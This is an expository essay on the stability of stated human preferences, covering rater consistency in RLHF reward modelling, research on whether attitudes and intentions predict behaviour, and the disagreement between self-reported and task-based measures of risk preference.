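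The noisy-preference view better explains what stays the same. Nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits were, and the Argentine voters kept their candidates. It also explains why people contradict themselves most often when two options are close in value. Both views can be right if people have firm preferences over some things and only a broad range for others, which is roughly what Ariely and colleagues propose.

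The evidence that familiarity, strong feelings and experience protect people from such effects is mixed. Earlier questions changed people's answers about an obscure monetary bill, and Converse's respondents gave steadier answers on issues they had raised themselves. But the Las Vegas gamblers knew about betting and still reversed their preferences, and people who heard the noise repeatedly were still influenced by the starting price. When the choice was relevant to them, the adolescents pointed out 11.1% of the swaps at the time, compared with 9.5% when it wasn't, though a study with 87 participants could have missed a moderate difference. Checking for these effects would be safer than assuming that respondents who care about a topic are immune to them.

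### Ratings that train AI systems

Chatbot developers rely heavily on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Few data sets show whether a rater would make the same choice twice. On Arena, for example, people vote between answers from different language models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that almost every vote on a given pair of models concerned a different prompt.

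*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small direct test. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once put to ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again, 75 in all, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

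As with Converse's panel, the repeat rate fits more than one explanation. If we ignore ties, raters could choose one option 80% of the time on every pair (.80² + .20² = .68), or have a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Researchers would need at least four judgements of each pair to tell these apart, and even then the share of pairs with four identical judgements would be 41% in the first case and 44% in the second.

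The difference affects how much a reward model could learn. If raters lean 80–20, a perfect model could predict 80% of their choices, but if they often choose at random, it could predict only 68%. For strong preferences, the repeat rate was 74%, which by the same reasoning puts the maximum at 85% if raters lean one way and 74% if they often choose at random. The reward model in the study predicted 72.8% of choices among pairs with a strong preference, so it may have learned nearly everything it could, or it may have missed a good deal.

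Changing the format also affects raters' choices, much as it did with the bets. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students score chatbot answers one at a time and, at another time, compare the same answers in pairs. The two formats gave the same result, either a preference for the same answer or no preference, in 60% of cases. Two different students who both compared pairs agreed almost as often, in 59% of cases. Most of the mismatches between formats involved a tie in one of them, and the preference reversed in only 12% of cases.

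Some reversals of this kind are reasonable. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment on two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the first, but people who saw them side by side preferred the second. A figure of 5,000 jobs means little without a comparison, so the people who saw both candidates had more information.

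Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings reflect no preference. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That example comes from 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is. They also compared harm ratings for three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 71% of comparisons, the same rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart.

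The less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is more than random noise. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain at least part of the pattern. If so, removing inconsistent raters would also remove people who sincerely think fewer requests are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve reward models.

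Wu tested choice blindness in this setting. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had selected it. They objected to only 9% of the swaps. This result is better evidence about raters' explanations than about their choices. The swap came after the choice, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, so a company would still record the choice the person made.

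What a reward model learns from inconsistent choices depends on whether the errors are random. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores determines how often the model expects people to choose one over the other:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose A 80% of the time, the fitted difference in scores is 1.39. If a random fifth of the choices are then recorded the wrong way round, A wins only 68% of the time and the difference shrinks to 0.75. Random errors therefore move the model's predictions closer to even but don't reverse its ranking. If two answers are equally good but raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, the model gives the longer answer a lead of 0.41, and collecting more choices of the same kind only reduces the uncertainty around that estimate.

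Wu tested the effect of errors by reversing some of the labels in a large set of human choices before training reward models on them. Reversing 10% at random lowered one model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, but reversing about 16% halved the average difference between its scores for chosen and rejected answers. Halving that difference in a larger model took 33%. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. But reversing all of the closest pairs probably overstates the harm from indecisive raters, because someone who can't decide between two answers will get only about half of such pairs "wrong".

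A score also doesn't show how preferences are distributed among raters. If A wins 70% of comparisons, 70% of raters may firmly prefer it, everyone may slightly prefer it, or 40% may firmly prefer it while the rest choose at random. A company might respond to the first case by giving different users different answers, but in the third case most raters have no preference to cater to.

Even a preference that raters would repeat the next day may change once they have used the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that people often revised their ratings of a chatbot's answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. They had learned something, so their first ratings needn't have been arbitrary. But a reward model trained on first ratings learns to favour answers that seem accurate when people read them, whether or not they turn out to be accurate.

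## Whether attitudes and values predict what people do

People can give steady, coherent answers for years and still act differently. The sociologist Richard LaPiere published the best-known attempt to show this in 1934. He had travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians, and only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and other establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to all of them asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

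LaPiere's study is a poor test of whether attitudes predict behaviour. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, and nearly half the establishments didn't answer. The question in the letter was about a whole group of people, while the staff had met two particular guests travelling with a white American. Only one establishment had refused the couple, so there was almost no variation in behaviour for attitudes to predict. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues add in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* that LaPiere asked the establishments what they would do, which is closer to measuring an intention than an attitude.

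Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have misunderstood LaPiere's point. On their reading, he used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, and he doubted that answers to a questionnaire reveal this tendency.

Corey's 1937 study had a better design because the attitudes and the behaviour came from the same people. He measured students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them mark their own tests, which gave them several opportunities to cheat. Their attitudes were almost unrelated to how much they cheated.

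Dozens of similar studies followed, and in 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed them. Correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above .30 and often near zero. Wicker concluded that there was little evidence for stable underlying attitudes that influence both what people say and what they do. If he was right, questionnaire answers could be reliable, coherent and stable for decades without revealing the kind of disposition researchers usually mean.

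### What larger reviews found

Later reviews were more encouraging. They were meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Ajzen and colleagues list several, including those by Kim and Hunter and by Eckes and Six. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, combined 88 studies, and *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) is larger. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, included only attitudes that people had just formed towards something unfamiliar.

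| Meta-analysis | Results combined | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Hunter, 1993 | 138 | .47 |
| Eckes and Six, 1994 | 396 | .39 |
| Kraus, 1995 | 88 | .38 |
| *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, 2005 (behaviour only) | 466 | .36 |
| Glasman and Albarracín, 2006 | 128 | .51 |

If attitudes and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .38 means that about 62% of people with above-average attitudes are also above average in their behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of that size is useful for studying a population but doesn't help much in predicting what one person will do. *Attitudes and behavior*, an earlier review, concluded that answers about attitudes could not serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures", and the later averages don't overturn that conclusion.

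Correcting for unreliable measurement raises Kim and Hunter's average correlation from .47 to .79, but Eckes and Six's only from .39 to .49. Kim and Hunter also corrected for the information lost when researchers record behaviour as a simple yes or no. Applying their correction to Eckes and Six's average would give about .66. As an estimate of the true strength of the link, .79 therefore depends heavily on the correction. A 2011 meta-analysis of health behaviours found a corrected correlation of just .31.

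The correlations also vary widely around these averages. Those in Kraus's review had a standard deviation of .21, so roughly a third were probably below .17 or above .59. The variation depends partly on how much the issue matters to people. Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed exam required for graduation, then gave them the chance to sign a petition against it and to volunteer for the campaign. Attitudes correlated with single acts at .24 to .42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and at .60 to .74 among the third with the most.

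Attitudes also seem to predict behaviour better when people have direct experience of the thing they are judging. In an experiment by Regan and Fazio, some participants tried five kinds of puzzle, while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. The correlation between their stated interest in each kind and what they later chose to play with was just over .50 in the first group and about .20 in the second. With 14 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. But an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 120 people, found correlations of .42 and .04, and meta-analyses show the same pattern.

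Analysing the reasons for an attitude can make the attitude less predictive of behaviour. In one experiment in Glasman and Albarracín's data, attitudes correlated with behaviour at .25 among people who had analysed their reasons and .54 among those who hadn't. In another, analysing reasons made little difference if the behaviour followed at once, but after five days the correlation was .27 with the analysis and .49 without it. The samples were small, and a third experiment found a correlation of .60 in both groups. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence that people are poor at knowing why they like things. People who base an attitude on the reasons that come to mind may act on it the same day but no longer hold it a week later.

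Glasman and Albarracín explain the link between attitudes and behaviour largely by stability. They found that attitudes predict later behaviour better when they are easy to recall and change little over time. They chose unfamiliar objects because past experience with familiar ones could have produced both an easily recalled attitude and the behaviour. A keen cyclist can say at once that she likes cycling, and she will probably cycle tomorrow, but her habit may explain both.

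*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* found that social pressure and difficulty both weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. A teenager who hates school may still graduate because his parents insist, and his behaviour then reveals little about his attitude.

One explanation for weak correlations is that people conceal their attitudes, especially about race. If so, measures that don't depend on candour should predict behaviour better than ordinary questions. The implicit association test, for example, infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. In a 2013 meta-analysis of behaviour towards members of other ethnic groups, these tests correlated with behaviour at .14 and ordinary questions at .19. These estimates come from only six and three samples respectively, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to think the indirect tests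 measure people's true attitudes more accurately. Older attempts to use disguised questions or physical reactions such as sweating did no better.

### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein argued in 1977 that many of the early failures came from mismatched measures of attitude and behaviour. They described an act by four elements: action, target, context and time. Someone might enrol (action) in a continuing education course (target) at a local college (context) the next time it runs (time). According to their principle of compatibility, a report predicts behaviour best when the two match on all four elements, defined equally broadly or narrowly.

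Many of the studies in Wicker's review violated this principle. In one, researchers measured white participants' attitudes towards African Americans in general. They then recorded whether each participant signed a petition for longer library hours after watching a black or white person sign it or refuse. Whether people signed may have depended mainly on how often they used the library.

The best evidence for the principle comes from eight studies in Kraus's review that varied only the compatibility of the attitude measure. General attitudes towards an object correlated with single acts at .13, while attitudes towards the act itself correlated at .54. In the terms used above, 54% of people with above-average general attitudes would behave in an above-average way, compared with 68% of those with above-average attitudes to the act.

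Comparisons between studies are less clear. Eckes and Six found that, across all their studies, attitudes to objects predicted behaviour better than attitudes to acts did. Attitudes to acts predicted it better only in studies that measured both. The comparisons within studies are more trustworthy, because studies of attitudes to objects may differ from the rest in their topics or methods.

Compatible questions can predict behaviour better but reveal less about dispositions. Terry and O'Leary measured people's attitudes to exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, over the next fortnight. These attitudes correlated at .53 with the exercise they reported two weeks later. But someone who favours such a precise programme may already be following it or have just signed up for a class. We could likewise ask the woman who ticked 7 whether she would take a particular insecure job this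 year. Her answer would probably predict her decision better than the 7 does, but we would learn much less from it about how she drives or invests.

### One act and many

A general attitude should be compared with a general pattern of behaviour. The psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in 1931 that two people may be equally favourable to something but express it in quite different acts. One churchgoer gives money, while another has none to spare and organises the picnic. A researcher who records only donations will conclude that the second person's attitude doesn't match her behaviour.

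Suppose that a disposition influences many acts and that any two of them correlate at only .10. If the disposition is all they share, each act correlates with it at √.10, or .32. So even a perfect measure of the disposition could predict a single act no better than that. But if we add up 20 acts, the particular influences on each partly cancel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the total has a reliability of

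(20 × .10) / (1 + 19 × .10) = 2 / 2.9 = .69

and a perfect measure of the disposition would correlate with it at √.69, or .83. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for an imperfect questionnaire whose scores correlate with the disposition at .70.

| Acts added together | Perfect measure | Imperfect questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .32 | .22 |
| 5 | .60 | .42 |
| 20 | .83 | .58 |
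| 100 | .96 | .67 |

Wicker observed that correlations between attitudes and behavior rarely exceed .30. That is about what we should expect for single acts even if dispositions exist and questionnaires measure them well, so such low correlations can't show that dispositions don't exist.

Fishbein and Ajzen tested the idea in 1974 by asking people which of 100 religious acts they performed. Several measures of attitude to religion generally predicted any single act poorly, but they correlated with the total across all 100 at .61 to .71. In the study of the proposed exam, attitudes correlated with single acts at .34 to .43 and with the sum of three acts at .60.

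Ajzen and colleagues stress that the acts measured need to represent the whole domain. Recording whether a man attends church on 20 Sundays gives a reliable measure of his churchgoing, but he may go only to please his wife. To learn how religious he is, we would also need to know whether he prays, donates or reads scripture when she is away.

Adding up many acts doesn't prove that a disposition exists. A person's acts can correlate because of a shared circumstance, such as living next door to a church, and adding them up makes the effect of that circumstance clearer, just as it would the effect of a disposition. Nor does it help predict a single decision. A landlord's attitudes may predict how he treats a hundred tenants overall without predicting whether he will turn away a particular one.

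Values are broader than most attitudes, so we should expect them to predict single acts even less well. A study in Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa found that people with altruistic values had more favourable attitudes to environmental issues, and that these attitudes correlated moderately with environmental behaviour. If a value affects an act only through an attitude, its correlation with the act is the value-attitude correlation multiplied by the attitude-act correlation. If both are .40, the value correlates with the act at only .16. But it would correlate at .42 with the total of 20 such acts if the acts correlated with each other at .10. Valuing nature can therefore shape a person's conduct quite strongly over a year even if it correlates only weakly with taking the bus on a particular day.

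### From intentions to behaviour

The theory of planned behaviour, which Ajzen developed from his earlier work with Fishbein, starts from a particular act and works backwards. The immediate cause of the act is an intention. The intention in turn depends on the person's attitude to the act, on how much social pressure they perceive (the "subjective norm"), and on how much control they think they have. In its simplest form,

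intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × norm + w₃ × control

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ between acts and between groups of people. The three components rest, respectively, on beliefs about the consequences of the act, what other people would approve of, and what would make the act easier or harder. In the theory, intentions follow consistently from these beliefs, even if the beliefs are false or prejudiced.

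The woman who rates herself as willing to take risks may like the idea of leaving her job to start a business, but not intend to do it because her family would object and she doubts that a bank would lend to her. Her attitude is real, but someone who watched only what she did would miss it.

In meta-analyses, intentions correlate with attitudes at .45 to .60, with norms at .34 to .42, and with perceived control at .35 to .46. Intentions correlate with behaviour at .53 on average, which McDermott (2016) notes means they account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Perceived control accounts for only about two more percentage points, though it added 12 points in one group of smokers, who felt they had little control over their smoking.

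Intentions predict behaviour well only while they last. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow asked students twice, five weeks apart, whether they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intentions correlated with reported studying at .58 among students whose intentions had stayed much the same, and at .08 among the others. In research on condom use, intentions correlated with behaviour at .60 when researchers measured it after a month and at .12 when they waited a year.

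These correlations don't show that intentions cause behaviour, since a habit could produce both. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore combined 47 experiments in which a treatment strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person ranked above about 75% of the control group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

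This difference is almost exactly what the ordinary correlation between intentions and behaviour would lead us to expect, although *The Intention-Behavior Gap* treats it as a sign of how often people fail to act on good intentions. If the whole correlation of .53 reflected the effect of intentions on behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behaviour by .53 × 0.66, or 0.35. So the experiments are consistent with intentions causing behaviour, though the match may be partly luck. Treatments can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching a skill, and McDermott notes that a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau gave a contrasting result.

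Some failures to act reveal little about what a person wants. People often say they forgot. Across 94 samples, asking people to decide when, where and how they would act improved their success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. If such a small prompt can get people to do what they said they would, many of them must have sincerely intended to do it.

### Saying yes and not doing it

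When people's actions don't match their stated intentions, it is mostly because they fail to do what they said they would. People who say they won't exercise or go for a cancer screening rarely end up doing it, but between 26% and 57% of those who say they will don't follow through. In a 1965 study, Linn asked white women whether they would be willing to be photographed with a black man, and later gave them the chance to agree to it. According to Kruglanski, 59% showed a discrepancy, which was strongest among women who had expressed more positive attitudes.

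Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that such people may be consistent, because refusing a guest by letter is easier than refusing one at the desk. Suppose anyone with more than 8 points on a 100-point scale of prejudice will refuse by letter, but only someone with more than 99 points will refuse in person. If prejudice is spread evenly over the scale, 92% will refuse by letter and 1% in person, which is close to what LaPiere found, and everyone will have acted on a fixed disposition. An innkeeper would be inconsistent if they accepted Chinese guests by letter and then turned them away at the door.

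A more recent study of bed and breakfasts fits Campbell's account. Owners were more likely to decline or ignore an emailed honeymoon booking when it came from a man in a same-sex relationship, but a different set of owners all accepted when the researchers telephoned. Both requests appeared real, so the study compares behavior in two situations, and refusing is easier by email.

Campbell's account does less well when money is involved. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal asked people whether they would contribute to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real payment. People who agreed only in the hypothetical case had attitudes to contributing that were no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times. Campbell's account implies that their attitudes should have been lukewarm, strong enough for a hypothetical yes but too weak for a real payment. However, the attitude ratings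 may have been inflated in the same way as the hypothetical promises, since neither required people to pay.

Economists call this overstatement hypothetical bias. How much it matters depends on what the answers are used for. If everyone promised twice what they would give, a charity that relied on the promises would budget for twice the money it received, but the promises would still rank donors correctly by generosity. The ranking becomes less accurate when some people exaggerate and others don't. In the scholarship study, some participants kept their word and others with equally favourable attitudes did not, which suggests that people do differ in this way.

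### When the behaviour is another answer

In many of these studies, the "behaviour" is itself a self-report. Fishbein and Ajzen gave people a list of 100 religious acts and asked which ones they had performed. Participants in the studies of exercise and of studying over the vacation also reported their own behaviour. Kraus found higher correlations when people reported their behaviour than when researchers observed it, and other meta-analyses show the same pattern.

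Some of that difference is probably spurious. A man who wants to seem devout can exaggerate both his love of the church and how often he prays. Adding up many acts can magnify this bias. Suppose that attitudes to religion are unrelated to religious conduct, but a wish to seem devout correlates at .30 with people's attitude scores and at .20 with each act they report. The attitude scores will then correlate at only .06 with any one reported act, but at about .27 with the total of 100 acts. A rise in the correlation after aggregation is therefore much better evidence of a disposition when someone else has recorded the acts.

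In a review by Randall and Wolff, the correlation between intentions and behaviour fell from .65 when less than a day separated them to .40 after a year or more. The decline was statistically significant only in studies that measured behaviour objectively. We would expect this if people's reports of what they did were biased towards what they had intended to do, or towards a stable idea of the kind of person they are.

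A study by Hepler and Albarracín is hard to interpret for the same reason. They asked people how much they liked 16 unrelated things, including taxidermy and soccer, and found that some people consistently like things more than others do. These people also reported taking part in more daily activities. They may really be more enthusiastic and do more, or they may just be more inclined to give high ratings and say they have done things. Only a record of how they spent their days could distinguish between these explanations.

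But observed behaviour is not automatically the better measure. A laboratory researcher usually sees a single act, while a person who says how often she exercised last month is summarising dozens of occasions. By the same arithmetic as before, such summaries could correlate more strongly with attitudes than single observed acts do, even if everyone answered honestly. To tell how much of the stronger correlation comes from aggregation and how much from people exaggerating to look good, researchers would have to observe the same people many times and compare the record with what they say.

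## Risk preference, where reports and choice tasks disagree

Many economists have held that self-reports are uninformative because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately. If they are right, a person's choices show what she is really like whenever they conflict with her answers. Willingness to take risks is a good test of that assumption because researchers have measured it in hundreds of ways, often in the same people.

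### Asking, counting and staging

Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, as the German panel's 0-to-10 question does. Frequency measures ask how often people do risky things, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the last seven days. Behavioural measures record what people choose in a task, such as a series of lotteries. In another popular task, people inflate a simulated balloon. Each pump earns them a little more money, but the balloon may burst and wipe out what they have earned, so someone who pumps more counts as more willing to take risks.

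Choice tasks have the advantage that researchers control the options. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, published by IZA World of Labor, explains that economists use theory to design these options so that people's decisions reveal their underlying tolerance for risk. Everyone also faces the same options, whereas reports of risky acts depend partly on opportunity, since someone without a car can't drive recklessly even if they would like to.

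### Thirty-nine measures in the same people

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, each tested for a full day in Basel or Berlin. Participants completed 22 propensity measures, 8 frequency measures, and 8 tasks that yielded 9 behavioural measures. Seven of the tasks paid real money. This table shows the average correlation between pairs of measures, after allowing for age, sex and study centre.

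| | Propensity | Frequency | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | .20 | | |
| Frequency | .13 | .18 | |
| Tasks | .06 | .03 | .08 |

The tasks hardly agreed with the questionnaires or with each other. Frey and colleagues also ranked all the participants on each task and averaged each person's ranks. The averages looked almost the same as if the ranks had been random.

In the previous section, adding up many acts revealed a disposition that was hard to see in single acts, and adding up tasks should help in the same way. If every pair of tasks correlated at .08, the total of all nine would have a reliability of .44. It would take more than 60 such tasks to reach the .85 that the total of the 22 propensity measures would have. But the total of the nine tasks would correlate at about .29 with the total of the propensity measures, far above the .06 that is typical between one task and one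 propensity measure. So the tasks and the questionnaires may well have something in common, even though any one task captures very little of it.

Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, which they call R. In their model, a measure can depend both on R and on a narrower factor, such as a taste for financial risk. R and seven narrower factors together explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R influenced many of the propensity measures and some reports of actual risky activities, such as smoking, but it explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. Thirteen of the 39 measures met a stricter rule for inclusion, and none of them was a task.

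After six months, 109 participants repeated the whole battery. The average test-retest correlation was .68 for propensity measures, .65 for frequency measures and .46 for tasks. The correlation for R, the general factor of risk preference, was .85, which Frey and colleagues take as evidence of a stable trait.

R, the general factor, partly reflects the choice of measures, since more than half of the battery consisted of propensity measures and the factor was likely to weight them more heavily. A battery of 30 tasks and 5 questionnaires might have produced a different factor, although tasks that barely correlate have little in common for any factor to capture. The high retest correlation doesn't establish what R is either, because a lasting self-image would also influence many questionnaires at once and still be there six months later.

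### How much of the disagreement is noise

The low correlations might only show that the tasks are noisy. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) brought much more data to this question in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined 33 long-running panels covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference.

To separate noise from real change, they fitted a curve to the test-retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years:

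correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ))

Here c is the share of the reliable variation that can change, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. With no time between tests, t is 0 and the correlation equals the reliability. The estimated reliability was .61 for propensity measures, .60 for frequency measures and .25 for behavioural measures. Propensity and frequency measures were somewhat less stable than questionnaires on major personality traits. Behavioural measures were less reliable than every other measure in the comparison, including people's reports of their emotions.

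By the same arithmetic as in the correction for attenuation, a propensity measure and a task with these reliabilities could correlate at no more than

√(.61 × .25) = .39

even if they measured exactly the same disposition. The next table compares such ceilings with the average correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues found.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
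|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity and task | .15 | .39 | .38 |
| Frequency and task | .02 | .39 | .05 |
| Propensity and frequency | .06 | .60 | .10 |

Noise accounts for much of the apparent gap between propensity measures and tasks. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between them from .15 to .38. Even then, they share only about 14% of their reliable variation, so we can't treat one as a substitute for the other.

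The low correlation between propensity and frequency measures is harder to explain by noise, because both are fairly reliable. People's descriptions of their appetite for risk were almost unrelated to how often they said they took risks. So self-reports disagree with each other as well as with choice tasks. Frey and colleagues found the opposite order, with propensity closer to frequency than to the tasks, but all the correlations between different kinds of measure were low in both data sets.

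Bagaïni and colleagues also tested the noise explanation. If noise were the main problem, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones, but reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures. Whether two measures were of the same kind explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life, such as gambling or health, explained 11.2%.

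These corrected figures are rough because they combine averages over very different measures. The reliability of frequency questions, for example, ranged from .18 for ethical risks to .91 for smoking. Bagaïni and colleagues also counted choices between hypothetical sums of money as behavioural, so some of their "tasks" resemble survey questions. That may be one reason their tasks agreed better with propensity measures than the tasks in Basel and Berlin did. Pairs of tasks correlated at .20 on average, close to the most that a reliability of .25 allows, but people usually completed both tasks in the same wave, when a passing mood could have influenced both.

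*The convergent and external validity of risk preference elicitation* uses data from 4,282 people in the Netherlands and a statistical method that corrects for measurement error. The correction improved the agreement between methods, but clear differences remained between stated and revealed preferences. This fits the table well, since it suggests that measurement error explains some of the disagreement but that the measures aren't interchangeable even without it.

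### Why a good experiment can rank people badly

Tasks from careful laboratories are less reliable than a single survey question, which Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. An effect, such as the one in their arrow flanker task, is easiest to replicate when everybody responds in much the same way, but a task can rank people consistently only if they differ. Experimenters and researchers who compare individuals therefore use "reliable" in nearly opposite senses.

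Suppose 100 people say what guaranteed sum they would accept instead of a 50% chance of winning 300 euros, which is worth 150 euros on average. Their average answer is 100 euros, and the random error in their answers has a standard deviation of 20 euros.

| Standard deviation of people's true values | Reliability | Average shortfall of 50 euros, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | .20 | 22 |
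| 40 euros | .80 | 11 |

In the first case, almost any sample would confirm that people are cautious about this gamble, so the task would work well in an experiment. But it would be nearly useless for ranking people by how cautious they are. In the second case, the task estimates the average effect less precisely but ranks people much better, even though the measurement error is the same.

Hedge and colleagues found an extreme example outside the study of risk. They showed students large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of S's. The students were consistently faster at naming the large letter, and on average this advantage was similar in both sessions. Yet the estimated reliability of the individual differences was zero, so a student's advantage in the first session didn't help predict their advantage three weeks later.

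*Clarifying the reliability paradox* emphasises that low reliability also shrinks the differences observed between groups. If men and women truly differed by half a standard deviation in risk appetite, a task with a reliability of .25 would show a difference of only a quarter of a standard deviation, because noise inflates the spread within each group.

Redesigning a task can make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with redesigned versions of standard attention tasks, which gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials per task. A reliability of .25 may therefore only show that the available risk tasks are bad at ranking people, and it isn't enough to conclude that behaviour is inherently unstable.

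Even if the tasks were more reliable, they might not measure a general appetite for risk. Frey and colleagues suggest that tasks with different formats and instructions lead people to construct different preferences on the spot, or to use different strategies. Someone may do well in a lottery task partly because she is good with numbers, and the payments may be too small for people to care about. Bagaïni and colleagues add that a highly structured task can override people's usual tendencies, just as a red light stops both bold and timid drivers.

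Economists have another explanation. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, point out that risk aversion is only one of several attitudes to risk in economic theory. Another is prudence, which leads people to save more when their future income becomes uncertain. If prudence influences a decision and a researcher measures only risk aversion, the task may predict the decision badly even if it measures risk aversion perfectly. If this explanation is right, choices can still reveal preferences, but the usual lotteries reveal only some of the preferences that influence decisions.

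### How people rate themselves

People who rate their own willingness to take risks can draw on years of decisions, whereas a lottery task covers only the choices they make in one session. *How People Know Their Risk Preferences*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that most of Arslan and colleagues' respondents looked back on their own experiences, and only a minority compared themselves with others. Respondents focused on familiar risks that they had taken voluntarily and could control. Most said that the risks they had taken in the past year had been worthwhile. In effect, they inferred their preferences from past choices, as economists would, but rarely from gambling, which laboratory lotteries most resemble.

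This account seems to conflict with the correlation of .06 between propensity and frequency measures. If people rate themselves by recalling the risks they have taken, those who report more risky acts should give themselves higher ratings. Researchers are probably counting different acts from the ones people think of. Panel surveys cover smoking, drinking and drugs, whose harm builds up slowly, and Arslan and colleagues' respondents hardly mentioned smoking. A woman who has smoked for thirty years may see no contradiction in calling herself cautious. Her answers about cigarettes will be very consistent, but addiction may explain that better than a preference for risk.

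### Do reports agree only because they are reports?

Frey and colleagues found that people's self-reported propensity to take risks correlated better with how often they reported taking them than with their behaviour in choice tasks. But the first two measures are both self-reports, so they may agree more closely because they share a method.

Part of the agreement may also come from overlap between the questions. Some propensity questionnaires ask how likely people are to do particular risky things, which is close to asking how often they do them. One of Frey and colleagues' frequency measures came from the same source as one of these questionnaires. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* avoids this overlap by asking people whether they are attracted to risks in areas such as health, finance and their careers, and asking separately how often they take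 risks. General risk preference did not predict that frequency well.

But the much larger panel data count against the sceptic's explanation. If a shared wish to impress strongly influenced both kinds of self-report, they should correlate well even without a common disposition, but their average correlation was only .06. The objection is more serious for the correlation of .41 between propensity measures, because people often answer such questions one after another on the same scale and may be trying to be consistent.

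Frey and colleagues also draw two arguments from research on impulsivity, a related trait. In a meta-analysis, other people's reports about the respondent correlated at about .5 with questionnaires and about .1 with tasks. This makes it less likely that self-reports are pure invention, although friends may have heard and believed the respondent's own stories. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control have also predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks did. That is stronger evidence, especially where researchers didn't rely on people to report their own outcomes, but it may not apply to risk because it concerns self-control.

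### Choosing something to check against

One measure can be used to check another only if it is the more trustworthy of the two, and most risk tasks are not. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and we compare two people chosen at random. With a reliability of .25, the person with the higher task score also has the higher true score about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a reliability of .61, the figure is about 79%. So if a woman rates herself 7 and then turns down a gamble, her refusal is weak evidence that her rating was wrong.

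This doesn't mean researchers should treat her answer as the standard. In the classical theory, a true score includes any constant bias, so the 79% would be just as high if everyone were reporting a stable but mistaken self-image. The weak relation between propensity and frequency measures also shows that a dependable rating may be a poor guide to whether someone smokes or drinks.

Choice tasks are still better than self-reports for some purposes. To find out whether people take more risks when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them, a researcher needs to watch them choose under both conditions. This question is about how a situation changes average behaviour, so a task can answer it even if it ranks individuals badly.

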